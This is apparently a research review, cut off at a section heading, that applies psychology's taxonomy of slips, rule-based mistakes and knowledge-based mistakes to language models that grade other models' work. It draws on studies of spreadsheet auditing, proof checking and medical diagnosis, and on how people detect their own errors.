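# Slips, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes in AI evaluators

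## What are slips, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes?

Psychologists who study human error first distinguish failures in carrying out a plan from failures in the plan itself. A slip is an action that departs from a sound intention because attention or execution failed. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a wrong plan. A rule-based mistake comes from applying a good rule where it does not fit, or from applying a bad rule. A knowledge-based mistake comes from faulty reasoning about an unfamiliar problem for which the person has no stored rule. The scheme grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s on absent-minded acts in daily life and on operators in industrial control rooms. It may also be useful for studying errors by the language models that AI developers now use to grade other language models' work. If these errors fall into the same types, knowing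 an error's type should help to predict whether more thinking would remove it.

A teacher marking school exercises can make all three types of error. Suppose the exercise is to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 whenever n is an odd whole number. The marking scheme gives four marks: one for writing n as 2k + 1, one for reaching n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), one for noticing that k(k + 1) is even (since either k or k + 1 must be even), and one for the conclusion.

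The first student follows this route correctly. The teacher judges all four steps correct and means to write 4, but she makes a slip and writes 3, the mark she gave the last nine scripts. On the next script, the phone rings after she marks the third step. When she comes back, she picks up the following script and never enters the fourth mark. This is a lapse, a failure of memory that leaves an intended step undone. Error researchers usually treat lapses together with slips.

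Another student writes that every odd number leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 5 or 7 when divided by 8, works out the squares 1, 9, 25 and 49, and points out that each leaves a remainder of 1. The teacher has a rule that checking a few examples proves nothing, and it has worked well for years. She sees four calculations and gives no marks. She has made a rule-based mistake by applying a good rule where it doesn't fit, because the four cases cover every odd number and the proof is complete.

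The last student hands in a drawing of a square of dots with an odd number on each side. One dot is in the middle, and the rest are divided into eight equal triangles. The teacher has never seen this proof and the marking scheme doesn't cover it, so she has to work out for herself whether the triangles always fit. She pictures neighbouring triangles sharing the dots along their common edge, decides that the student has counted those dots twice, and gives no marks. In fact, the triangles don't overlap, and the drawing can be made for any odd square. The teacher has made a knowledge-based mistake. It looks the same on the mark sheet as the rule-based one, a zero instead of a four, because the types differ in how she reached the wrong mark.

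### Slips and mistakes

The psychologist Donald Norman shaped much of how slips are studied today. His paper *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend to perform, and examines roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, to explain how slips happen. It explains them using schemas, organised units of memory that can each direct part of an action. An intention is a parent schema that activates child schemas for the component steps. Each child schema starts to run once the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough, and the more active the schema is, the less closely the situation has to match.

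Norman gives the example of driving home from the university on a day when he wants to stop at the fish store. The two routes are almost the same, so he plans the trip as his usual drive with one detour. If the schema for the detour is not active enough at the junction where it should start, he continues on his usual route and arrives home without fish. He calls this a capture error, in which a frequent or well-learned sequence of actions takes over from a similar one that the person meant to perform. The teacher who writes her tenth 3 in a row makes a similar error.

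Norman did not count errors in choosing goals, making decisions or solving problems as slips. These are roughly what later writers call mistakes. James Reason, the British psychologist whose work joined the two fields, separates slips from mistakes with a series of questions in the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008). He first asks whether the person intended to act. If not, the act was involuntary and is not an error. If the act was intended, he asks whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they went as planned but still missed their goal, the fault probably lies in the plan, and the error is a mistake.

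*Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's memoir, reproduces his working definition of error, which covers only planned sequences of mental or physical activity that miss their goal without the intervention of chance. A failure caused by bad luck is therefore not an error. Good luck, likewise, does not make a performance correct. A golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree onto the green has not played correctly, and a teacher whose two wrong marks happen to cancel has not marked correctly, even though her total is right.

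The border between slips and mistakes is also less clean than the definitions suggest. Norman counts mode errors as slips. In a mode error, someone misreads the situation and then does what would have been right if their reading had been correct. A lecture slide on human error by Johnson, in *Rasmussen*, counts the misclassification of situations as a rule-based error. The error of the teacher who mistook an exhaustive argument for a handful of examples could therefore count as either a slip or a rule-based mistake. This report follows Reason, who counts applying an ill-fitting rule as a mistake.

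### Rasmussen's three levels of performance

The division of mistakes came from engineering. Jens Rasmussen, of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, worked on automated plants that need people mainly when something unforeseen happens. He wanted to predict what operators would do in both routine and unforeseen conditions, and doubted that one quantitative model could cover both. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) instead proposed three levels of performance, skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based, which are known as the SRK framework.

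Skill-based performance runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. A cyclist, for example, usually cannot say how she rides. In rule-based performance, a person in a familiar situation strings such routines together by following a stored rule. She may have learned the rule from experience or from someone else's instructions, or worked it out on an earlier occasion, and she can generally put it into words. Knowledge-based performance begins when experience offers no rule. The person has to make the goal explicit, think up a plan and test it against the goal, either by trial and error or in her head using a mental model, which is an internal picture of how the parts of a system work together.

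The term "knowledge-based mistake" can mislead. "Knowledge-based" refers to reasoning from an understanding of the problem, which a person may do with a great deal of knowledge or very little, so a knowledge-based mistake is not the same as an error caused by not knowing a fact. Rasmussen also warned that the levels interact rather than being alternatives, and that the boundary between skill and rule shifts with training and attention. For example, a new teacher looks up the mark for each step, but after two hundred scripts she hardly notices that she is following a marking scheme.

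Each level uses a different kind of information. Signals are continuous readings of where things are and how they move. Signs are cues that trigger a stored action, through convention or past experience. Symbols stand for concepts and relations, which a person can use to reason and calculate. The same object can supply all three, depending on how the person interprets it, as Rasmussen showed with a flowmeter on a control panel. An operator who corrects each drift to keep the needle at its set point is using the reading as a signal. If the reading is wrong with the valve closed, and the operator follows a standing rule to recalibrate the meter, the reading is serving as a sign. If it is still wrong after recalibration, the rule no longer helps. The operator then has to treat the reading as a symbol, a fact about flow in a pipe, and work out what could be causing it, such as a leak.

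People find this last shift hard. Rasmussen's evidence was the testimony that operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant gave to Congress after the 1979 accident. One of them, Frederick, explained that he had read a gauge in the light of the emergency procedure, which was written for the accidents the designers foresaw. This reading led him to the wrong conclusion about what was happening in the plant. His colleague Faust described the crew going through several procedures to find the one that covered their case. No such procedure existed, so they were searching for a rule when they needed to reason about the reactor.

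### The Generic Error-Modelling System

Reason became interested in error in the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into the teapot while making tea as his cat howled to be fed. As Darby recounts, Reason later used Rasmussen's levels to sort errors into skill-based slips, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes. The resulting model, the Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS), also describes the order in which a person moves from one level to the next.

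1. The person carries out a routine sequence and checks from time to time that it is going as intended. The teacher ticks her way down the standard proof.
2. A check turns up a problem. The next line of the script is not in the scheme.
3. The person looks at the features of the problem and searches memory for a familiar pattern with a rule attached to it. If one seems to fit, she applies it, sees whether the problem has gone away, and returns to the routine. If it has not, she tries another.
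4. When no rule fits, she falls back on a mental model. She may look for an analogy with something she understands better, work out what must be going on, devise an answer and try it. As soon as she recognises something, she goes back to working by rule.

Slips and lapses therefore occur before a person notices a problem, and mistakes occur after. Johnson, in *Building on Rasmussen's Work*, similarly describes control as typically skill-based until a person detects an error, and rule-based or knowledge-based afterwards. This account depends heavily on the checks in the first step. Norman had already inferred that they must exist, because people sometimes catch a slip just as it begins, which requires a monitoring mechanism separate from whatever chose and started the action.

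People facing a strange proof look for a rule (the third step) before they reason it through (the fourth), though in principle they could reason it through at once. One reason is that rules take less effort. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* (2023), which draws on Reason, describes the search for packaged answers as human nature, and rules as simple to adopt and quick to use. Reason writes of a reluctant rationality: people prefer automatic, parallel processing even when the task demands slow, step-by-step work. Another reason is limited attention. Rasmussen observed that only a few elements of a problem fit within the span of attention at one time, so a person must handle interconnected causes through a series of separate operations, and seldom goes back to try another path.

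The habit is also sensible. Reason argues that when the mind lacks part of what it needs for a correct response, it falls back on one that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context, and such a response has usually worked before. But this means a person may never reach the fourth step. The teacher who rejected the remainder argument found a rule that seemed to fit, so she had no reason to look further and never weighed the argument.

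### How performance fails at each level

At the skill-based level, the most common failure is what Norman called capture and Reason calls strong habit intrusion. Reason puts it at about 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips. The person carries out a complete, well-organised action, but it belongs to something else they often do in a similar place with similar objects. This tends to happen when a change of goal or circumstances requires a departure from routine and the person's attention is elsewhere. A small lapse of attention can have serious consequences. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. He normally drove that route in a single-decker, and told the inquest that he had not been thinking about the height of his vehicle.

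A person who returns to a task after an interruption has to judge how far she had got. She skips a step if she overestimates her progress, as the teacher did after her phone call, and repeats one if she underestimates it. In these cases, the check itself causes the error. *The "Science" of Human Error*, a University of New Mexico course module that reproduces Reason's 1990 list of failure modes, therefore divides skill-based failures into inattention and overattention, which means checking at the wrong moment.

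Rule-based mistakes can come from misapplying a good rule. The first exception to a rule is especially dangerous, because someone who has never known the rule to fail has no reason to suspect that it will. The exception often has countersigns, which are features that show the usual rule does not hold. They are easy to miss among the features that do match, especially when there is a lot of information to take in. In Reason's example, a general practitioner sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the signs of meningitis. In the remainder proof, the countersign was the student's opening sentence, which said that there were only four cases. People may also apply a strong rule over a weaker one that fits the case better, because a rule gains strength each time it succeeds. "Examples prove nothing" was the stronger rule here because it had been right on hundreds of scripts, while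 "a check of every case is a proof" had come up perhaps twice.

Other rules are bad from the start. A person may have learned to recognise a situation by the wrong features, or may recognise it correctly but attach the wrong action to it. Some bad rules give the right result most of the time, so people keep using them. Reason cites a technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster. He habitually bent old wires back when he should have removed them. A teacher who assumes that a long proof is a careful one is using the same kind of rule.

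Reason adds a further form, the failure to apply a good rule, which can be an error or a violation. The taxonomy of errors does not cover violations, which he describes in the chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour* as usually deliberate but not malevolent departures from procedure, such as skipping a required second reading to finish by six.

At the knowledge-based level, the difficulties start with the limited working memory that Rasmussen described. A person cannot hold a whole unfamiliar argument in mind, so she attends to part of it and tends to overlook the rest. Her mental model is also incomplete or wrong in places, like the teacher's picture of triangles with shared edges, so she can reason faultlessly from it and still reach a false conclusion. Once she has settled on an explanation, confirmation bias leads her to look for evidence in its favour and discount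 the rest. She is also overconfident about her plan as a whole, because having put effort into it, she takes it to be more complete than it is. Reason's list also includes biased reviewing, in which someone checks her own reasoning and is too easily satisfied that she has considered everything.

He also illustrates the types with medication errors. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a kidney patient makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment because he does not know that kidney disease calls for one makes a knowledge-based mistake. The last example does not fit the definition well, since the doctor is missing a fact and may not have reasoned at all.

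### AI evaluators and added deliberation

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text, one word or piece of a word at a time. It is called an AI evaluator, judge or grader when it does a teacher's job on the output of another model or a person, by scoring it, comparing it with other output or marking it as correct. The evaluator receives a prompt containing the work and some instructions, and it returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter data and train new models, so an evaluator's errors can affect much more than the answer it misjudged.

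The evaluator's task takes several forms. In scoring, it reads one answer and rates it on a scale, often using a rubric like a teacher's marking scheme. In a pairwise choice, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. It doesn't have to decide whether either is right, and it picks a winner even if both are worthless. In marking against a reference, the prompt includes a correct answer or a model solution, and the evaluator decides whether the work agrees with it. This can be as simple as recognizing that 0.5 and ½ are the same number, but it is harder in cases like the dot drawing, where a sound proof has hardly a line in common with the reference.

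Added deliberation means extra computation before the final verdict, and it also comes in three forms. First, the evaluator can write a longer step-by-step analysis of the work before giving a verdict. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the evaluator can use its intermediate results. Second, the same model or another one can review the work together with the first verdict, then confirm or change that verdict. Third, the developer can collect several verdicts on the same work, from repeated runs of one model or from different models, and combine them by majority vote for choices and usually by averaging for scores.

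Added deliberation means only that the evaluator does more with the material it already has. Giving it a search engine, a reference solution or a better rubric may improve a verdict a good deal, but this doesn't count as added deliberation because it gives the evaluator new material.

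## How do expert and novice reviewers differ in the errors they make?

Researchers who study reviewers often plant errors in a piece of work, give it to people with different amounts of experience, and count how many each person finds. Each planted error imitates an author's error, and failing to notice it is a reviewer's error, which may be of a different type. A mistyped figure is an author's slip, but an accountant may overlook it because her attention wandered (a slip), because she trusts any figure that comes from the bank (a rule-based mistake), or because she tried to work out what the figure should be and got it wrong (a knowledge-based mistake). A detection rate measures how often reviewers miss such an error, but usually doesn't show why.

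A common summary is that novices err because they lack knowledge and experts because they apply familiar rules too readily. The Generic Error-Modelling System makes this plausible. An expert has more rules than a novice and has seen each of them succeed more often, so she should sooner find one that seems to fit and should less often reason the problem through. A novice has few rules to try, and she may not know the fact that would expose the error or may have to reason from a mental model with large gaps.

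### Spreadsheet auditing

Spreadsheets suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can put an error in a single cell and know what a reviewer should find. Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993), in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students to check six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors in either the accounting or the formulas. The errors were simple and conspicuous, yet on average people found only about 55 per cent of them. The accountants found more of the accounting errors than the students did, as one would expect if the students did not know the correct treatment. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but found no more of the formula errors.

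Fifteen years later, *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) found the opposite for formulas. The study gave a workbook with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 second-year accounting and finance students. Participants had to correct each error in the workbook, so the rates below measure correction, not just detection.

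| Type of planted error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as misspellings | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| Violations of company rules | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry, such as numbers stored as text | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Formulas | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The professionals also finished sooner, in 28 minutes on average, compared with 36 for the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the results differ because Galletta and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their spreadsheet expertise, whereas Bishop and McDaid recruited professionals they already knew to be experienced. This may be right, since novices who overrate their skill would be counted as experts. But there were only 13 professionals, and they worked in their own time while the students worked in class, so the comparison does not settle the matter.

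The figures for company rules are more informative about why novices err. This type of error shows the widest gap between the groups, even though the students had the knowledge they needed. One planted error, for example, was overtime pay for an employee who was not entitled to it, and every participant had received the rule in the instructions that only employees with codes B or C could receive overtime. The students did not apply what they knew to the right row, which in Reason's terms is a failure to apply a good rule, or perhaps a lapse.

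Both groups did very badly at finding clerical errors, but these figures may not show much about error, because most of the professionals considered misspellings irrelevant. In an earlier experiment by Howe and Simpkin with almost the same workbook, 228 students who had been told to expect spelling errors found 66 per cent of them. A reviewer who leaves a misspelling alone because she doesn't think correcting it is her job has carried out her plan as intended. Whether the plan was wrong depends on what the person who commissioned the review wanted.

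The professionals did worse than the students on at least one formula. It was meant to display a warning when total expenses passed 70,000, a limit stated on the sheet, but the formula contained 7,000. Only 38 per cent of the professionals corrected the error, compared with 58 per cent of the students. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the formula's logic so easily that they did not inspect it closely enough to notice the missing zero. If so, this is a good example of experts applying a rule too readily, by assuming that a formula with the right form is correct. However, there were only 13 professionals, five of whom corrected the error, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

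Finding an error and correcting it are also different skills. Another faulty formula took a figure from the wrong cell of a different sheet. Again, 38 per cent of the professionals corrected it, but a further 46 per cent noticed the error and replaced it with something that was also wrong. A simple count of corrections would not distinguish these people from those who missed the error.

If novices lack knowledge, teaching them what kinds of error exist ought to help. Purser and Chadwick (2008), in *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users...*, compared professionals who regularly used spreadsheets with students at the University of Greenwich, using exercises that required no specialist knowledge. Experience and awareness of error types both improved people's ability to identify errors. Awareness helped particularly with qualitative errors, such as poor design,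 which do not make any figure wrong yet but may do so later. These faults don't show in a spreadsheet's results, so a reviewer is unlikely to look for them unless she knows that they count as faults. For errors of this kind, the summary seems right that novices lack knowledge.

### Checking mathematical proofs

A reviewer checking a proof must judge whether each statement follows from what came before. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University to judge six short arguments as valid or invalid, with no time limit. Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes. All 12 mathematicians rejected all three, while only 9, 7 and 10 of the 18 students rejected the respective arguments, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

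Eleven students accepted one of these arguments, which is meant to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Its second line states that n = 3m, which assumes what it is supposed to prove. It then squares 3m to get 9m² and concludes that the proof is complete. Eight students accepted another argument, on prime numbers, which relies on the false claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3.

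The students who made these errors seem to have known what to check for but not to have checked it well. The errors do not look like gaps in mathematical knowledge, since the students had good school results and two semesters of proof-based university courses, and could all have checked that 9 is 3 times 3. They also seem to have understood what a proof is. Inglis and Alcock cite an earlier study by Weber, in which few successful undergraduates thought that checking examples could prove a theorem, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments.

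The mathematicians rejected all three flawed arguments, which is also some evidence against the view that experts jump to conclusions. An expert who had seen hundreds of correct proofs about divisibility might have accepted a flawed one because it looked similar. However, the arguments were short and the mathematicians knew they were meant to look for mistakes, so the conditions favoured careful reading.

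On the other three arguments the mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. These splits don't show that anyone erred, because the arguments may not have had a right answer. Five mathematicians rejected an argument that earlier researchers had used as their example of a genuine proof. One mathematician complained that an argument had most of the ingredients in the wrong order. On another argument, about the integral of 1/x, a mathematician objected that it was unclear which definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function the author was using. Inglis and Alcock suggest that some mathematicians may have spotted problems that others missed, or that they may have held different standards for how much an author can leave out. If their standards differed, the disagreement isn't an error of any type, and more skill wouldn't remove it.

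### Search, recognition and decision errors

A wrong verdict does not show whether the reviewer overlooked the relevant detail or saw it and misjudged it. Radiologists face the same problem when a colleague misses a tumour that is plainly visible on an X-ray in hindsight. Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody tackled it in the 1970s by recording where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. They divided missed nodules into three classes:

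- In a search error, the radiologist's gaze never comes close enough to the nodule to pick it up.
- In a recognition error, the gaze lands on the nodule but moves on too soon for the radiologist to have recognised it as something that needs a decision.
- In a decision error, the radiologist looks at the nodule for some time and still reports nothing.

A single class in this scheme can include several of Reason's error types. A radiologist who means to examine a corner of the image but forgets has a lapse, while one whose usual scanning pattern leaves out that corner has a bad rule. Both make a search error. Similarly, a decision error might come from a rule that a certain kind of shadow is harmless or from faulty reasoning about an unusual one. Still, the classes narrow down the possible causes and suggest different remedies. For example, a checklist may help prevent search errors but won't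 do much about decision errors.

Bishop and McDaid had a similar record for spreadsheets, because their software logged every cell that a participant selected. Across 44 participants, the share of cells inspected accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the number of errors corrected, which suggests that many misses were search errors. The figure probably overstates the connection, though, because Bishop and McDaid counted a cell as inspected if the participant edited it, so every correction also added to the number of cells inspected. Search errors also cannot explain why some professionals failed to correct the missing zero, since nearly all of them visited that cell exactly twice. Those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds there on the first visit and 12 on the second, and those who failed to correct it spent only slightly less.

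Inglis and Alcock used cameras hidden in the screen to record eye movements as participants read the proofs. Total reading time did not differ significantly between students and mathematicians, but students gave 55 per cent of it to formulae, compared with 45 per cent for the mathematicians. Both groups looked at the formulae for about the same total time, and the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved between lines about 50 per cent more often, mainly back and forth between neighbouring lines.

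Inglis and Alcock think these extra movements were searches for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. Some lines, such as a definition, don't need a warrant. They tested their explanation on the argument about primes by counting how often a reader went from a line to the one before it and back again. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these return trips where a warrant was needed than where it was not, and students made 5.0 more. Since the students also went back more often where a warrant was needed, they may have recognised that a step needed justifying but put less effort into finding the justification. Or they may have been worse at recognising where one was needed. Eye movements can't distinguish these explanations, because they show where a person looks but not how she interprets what she sees.

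Eye movements can, however, correct people's accounts of how they read. Mathematicians in an earlier study had described skimming a proof for its overall structure before reading the details. In this experiment, mathematicians took half of their reading time, on average, to reach the last line, which is too long for a quick first skim. One said afterwards that she normally skimmed first, but her eye movements did not fit that description. The arguments may have been too short to need skimming, but it is still risky to rely on an expert's account of how she reached a verdict.

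Eye-tracking can also show that a reviewer went wrong despite looking in the right place. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) gave 19 hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) 12 written cases, each with a diagnosis that a colleague had supposedly suggested. Residents diagnosed 57 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Residents who were misled by a wrong suggestion looked at the findings that pointed to the right diagnosis for 3.9 seconds on average, almost as long as residents who accepted a right suggestion (4.0 seconds). On average, they therefore made recognition or decision errors rather than search errors. In the 22 cases where a resident overruled a wrong suggestion and got the diagnosis right, the resident looked at those findings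 for 6.3 seconds on average.

A resident who knows the right disease well may notice that the suggestion doesn't fit and go back to the relevant findings for that reason, so a longer look would not necessarily have prevented the others' mistakes. Staal and colleagues lean towards this explanation and think knowledge of the particular case may matter most. The residents' confidence stayed between 64 and 67 per cent whether they were right or wrong, so it was no guide to their accuracy.

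### Do experts err by rule and novices from ignorance?

The most direct comparison of errors at different levels of experience comes from research on medical diagnosis. Groves and colleagues gave written clinical problems to doctors with different amounts of experience and looked at where their reasoning failed, as described in *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* (Sibbald, McKinney and colleagues, 2012). Experienced physicians' errors mostly came from misidentifying critical features of the case, while doctors at an intermediate stage more often failed to come up with the correct hypothesis.

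This reading fits the summary fairly well but goes beyond the finding. A doctor who misreads a critical feature may go on to apply a rule that would be right for the case she thinks she has, as in Reason's example of the general practitioner who takes meningitis for flu. But the misreading could also be a failure of perception that occurs before any rule comes into play. A doctor who never thinks of the right disease may not know enough about it, or she may know it well and fail to recall it when she needs it.

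Comparing proportions can also mislead. Suppose a trainee and an experienced physician see the same 100 cases. Each misreads the features in 10, but the trainee fails to think of the right disease in another 20 and the physician in only 3. Misread features then make up a third of the trainee's errors and over three quarters of the physician's, only because the physician makes fewer errors of the other kind. To show that experts apply rules too readily, a study would have to find that they misapply rules more often than novices do on the same cases, not just that such errors make up most of their total.

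Sibbald and colleagues' own experiments provide some evidence against the stronger claim. They tested 26 cardiology residents and 25 third-year medical students on a mannequin that simulated heart conditions. In half of the test cases, the examiner mentioned a wrong diagnosis that a colleague had supposedly made. The students gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 60 per cent after this remark, compared with 76 per cent without it. The remark had no significant effect on the residents, although it pointed them to a more common condition with similar signs, the kind of familiar pattern that ought to tempt an expert. The experiments do not compare the two groups directly, because the groups faced different conditions and the students took the test up to two days after their practice session, while the residents took it immediately. But the result does suggest that novices can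 accept a ready-made answer at least as readily as experts, perhaps because even people with few rules of their own can apply the rule "trust a colleague".

Missing knowledge therefore best explains novices' mistakes when only someone who knows a particular fact or category can recognise the error, as with the accounting errors or the design faults in spreadsheets. It is a poor explanation for the overtime payments and the flawed proofs, where the novices had what they needed but seem to have lacked the habit of checking each step against it. This habit is itself a kind of knowledge, but if "missing knowledge" included it, the explanation would predict very little, because almost any novice error would count.

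Less evidence supports the account of experts. The missing zero and the findings of Groves and colleagues are consistent with it, but five professionals out of 13 are too few to show that experts did worse than students, and the work on diagnosis concerns the mix of errors. The mathematicians, who had the most practice of anyone in these studies, used it to check more. Perhaps experts over-apply rules mainly when the work looks routine and they have no reason to suspect it. None of these experiments tested that, since all the reviewers knew they were there to judge the work.

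### Where experience does not help

In *Spreadsheet Errors*, a review of the research, Panko (2000) concluded that people who inspect a spreadsheet alone, cell by cell, catch only about half of the errors, even if they are experienced developers. Experience may not do much to stop people making errors either. In one experiment he describes, 24 per cent of the spreadsheets built by MBA students with at least 250 hours of development experience contained errors, compared with 35 per cent of those built by less experienced students. The difference was not significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage.

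Part of the explanation is that some errors are hard for almost everyone. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko had 60 undergraduates look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 per cent and groups found 83 per cent. The groups found no new errors and only pooled what their members had already found. They missed 17 per cent of the errors, but would have missed only about 5 per cent (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37) if every error had been equally hard and each student had independently missed 37 per cent of them.

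Bishop and McDaid got a similar result without group discussion, which might lose some members' findings. They combined the corrections of every possible trio of their students on paper, and the trios corrected an average of 81 per cent of the errors. If the students had missed errors independently at the same individual rate, the average would have been about 93 per cent. The students were missing many of the same errors, which would not happen if misses were mostly random lapses of attention spread evenly across the workbook.

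Whether reviewers catch an error depends largely on its type. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) collects rough detection rates from several studies of spreadsheet development and testing. Reviewers catch 85 to 99 per cent of slips such as typing errors, 40 to 60 per cent of errors in formulas, and almost no errors in the overall model, such as leaving out a cost. Detection falls similarly in proofreading, where people catch about 85 to 95 per cent of misspellings that do not form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70 per cent of those that do, such as "love" for "live". A reader has to work out what the sentence is supposed to mean to notice that "love" is wrong, but not to notice that "ther" is.

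Omissions are even harder to detect, because nothing in front of the reviewer looks wrong. Every formula may be correct and every figure may match its source. To notice that a cost is missing, she has to know what the spreadsheet was supposed to contain. Panko therefore recommends that inspectors learn a model's requirements and logic before they check its cells. An expert may be able to infer some of the requirements from experience, but if the missing item is specific to the project, she has little advantage over a novice.

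## Which human errors does further deliberation correct?

A reviewer can't quickly gain years of experience, but she can spend longer on a piece of work. The extra thought corrects an error only if she finds the error, or at least comes to doubt her verdict, and is able to reach a better one. Psychologists have mostly studied how people find their own errors, by recording when and how they catch them in everyday and laboratory tasks. Medical researchers have tested the whole process by giving doctors more time, or a procedure for reconsidering a diagnosis, and counting how many diagnoses the doctors get right.

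### How people catch their own errors

In *The detection of errors*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Reason predicted that people would detect skill-based errors quickly but have more trouble with rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes, which they often notice only when something or someone else intervenes. Alexander (1998) describes this prediction and some related laboratory work in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*.

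In 1984 Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. They detected 87 per cent of their execution errors, which are much like slips, but only 52 per cent of their errors in choosing a method, which are mistakes. According to the reference page *Human Error Types*, people detect 75 to 95 per cent of their skill-based errors, or 86 per cent on average. The same page classes 61 per cent of all errors as skill-based, 27 per cent as rule-based and 11 per cent as knowledge-based. Skill-based errors are the most common because people perform far more routine actions than anything else, although any single knowledge-based task is more likely to go wrong. An overall detection rate therefore mostly describes slips, and it can be high even when people miss many of their mistakes.

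Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, attribute the difference to what a person can compare her action with. A slip conflicts with her intention, so she can notice it from the action itself or from its result, whereas a mistake matches her intention and only the result can reveal it. The teacher who writes 3 when she means 4 may see the mismatch when she glances at the mark sheet. The teacher who rejects the remainder proof means to write 0 and does, so checking the mark against her intention won't reveal the error.

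Lapses fit this explanation less neatly. A forgotten step also conflicts with an intention, but there is no action to compare with that intention, so the person notices the lapse only if she remembers what she meant to do. Blavier and colleagues conclude that omissions are harder to detect than any other error.

A study by Rizzo and colleagues in 1987 complicates the picture further. Sixteen people thought aloud while they worked with a computer database under two conditions. In one, the complexity of the task varied between sessions. In the other, they looked for a different item in the same record each time. They made 1,277 errors in all and detected 1,097. Rizzo and colleagues distinguished errors that a person suddenly noticed, errors she found after a result struck her as odd, and errors she found in a routine check when she suspected nothing. Alexander gives these shares, some of which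 do not add up to exactly 100 per cent:

| How the person detected the error | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying complexity: noticed suddenly | 72% | 42% | 15% |
| Varying complexity: odd result | 4% | 35% | 57% |
| Varying complexity: routine check | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Varying complexity: not detected | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Same record: noticed suddenly | 82% | 82% | 29% |
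| Same record: odd result | 4% | 10% | 37% |
| Same record: routine check | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Same record: not detected | 5% | 6% | 32% |

People did not clearly detect a larger share of slips than of mistakes. When complexity varied, they missed about the same share of all three error types, and when the record stayed the same, only knowledge-based mistakes had a different detection rate. The way people found their errors differed more consistently between types. They usually noticed slips at once, while they more often found knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked wrong, and then had to work out why. Routine checks found no more than 10 per cent of any type, though people may not have made many such checks.

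### When the result shows nothing

In daily life, too, people often notice errors from their results. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* classifies the ways in which people noticed nearly 600 errors that they had recorded in diaries. Alexander reports that in a diary study by Sellen with 75 participants, people noticed 39.5 per cent of their errors from the outcome and only 11.2 per cent from the action itself. In another 7.6 per cent of cases, a physical obstacle prevented them from continuing, such as a key that didn't fit, and someone else pointed out 15.6 per cent. Most of the remainder were lapses, which Sellen treated separately. A diary can only include errors that came to light, so these figures don't show how many errors went unnoticed.

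To detect an error from its outcome, a person must have some expectation of what should happen, be able to observe what does happen, and connect the difference with what she did. In a 1962 hospital study by Barker, an observer saw nine nurses make 93 medication errors, more than a third of them missed doses, and the nurses noticed none. They had little chance of noticing, since complications from a wrong dose looked like effects of the illness or a reaction to the drug.

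Reviewers are often in the same position as these nurses. A teacher who marks a valid proof as wrong sees the low mark she expected, so nothing prompts her to think again unless the student complains. Spreadsheet auditors and journal referees may wait years to learn that they approved something false. Reviewers therefore probably catch a smaller share of their own mistakes than participants did in the database study, where a bad query soon returned a strange answer.

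A second person can sometimes reveal an error when the outcome does not. Blavier and colleagues cite work by Woods in which operators easily detected their own execution errors but needed someone with a fresh view to find their errors of diagnosis, because they had become fixed on their own picture of the system. They also cite experiments by Doireau and colleagues in which observers detected an operator's mistakes more easily than the operator's slips, the reverse of the usual finding for self-detection. This makes sense, because an observer can't see what the operator intended but can compare the operator's plan with her own. Having a colleague check a verdict may therefore catch different errors from giving the original reviewer more time.

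### Who detected the errors of aircrews

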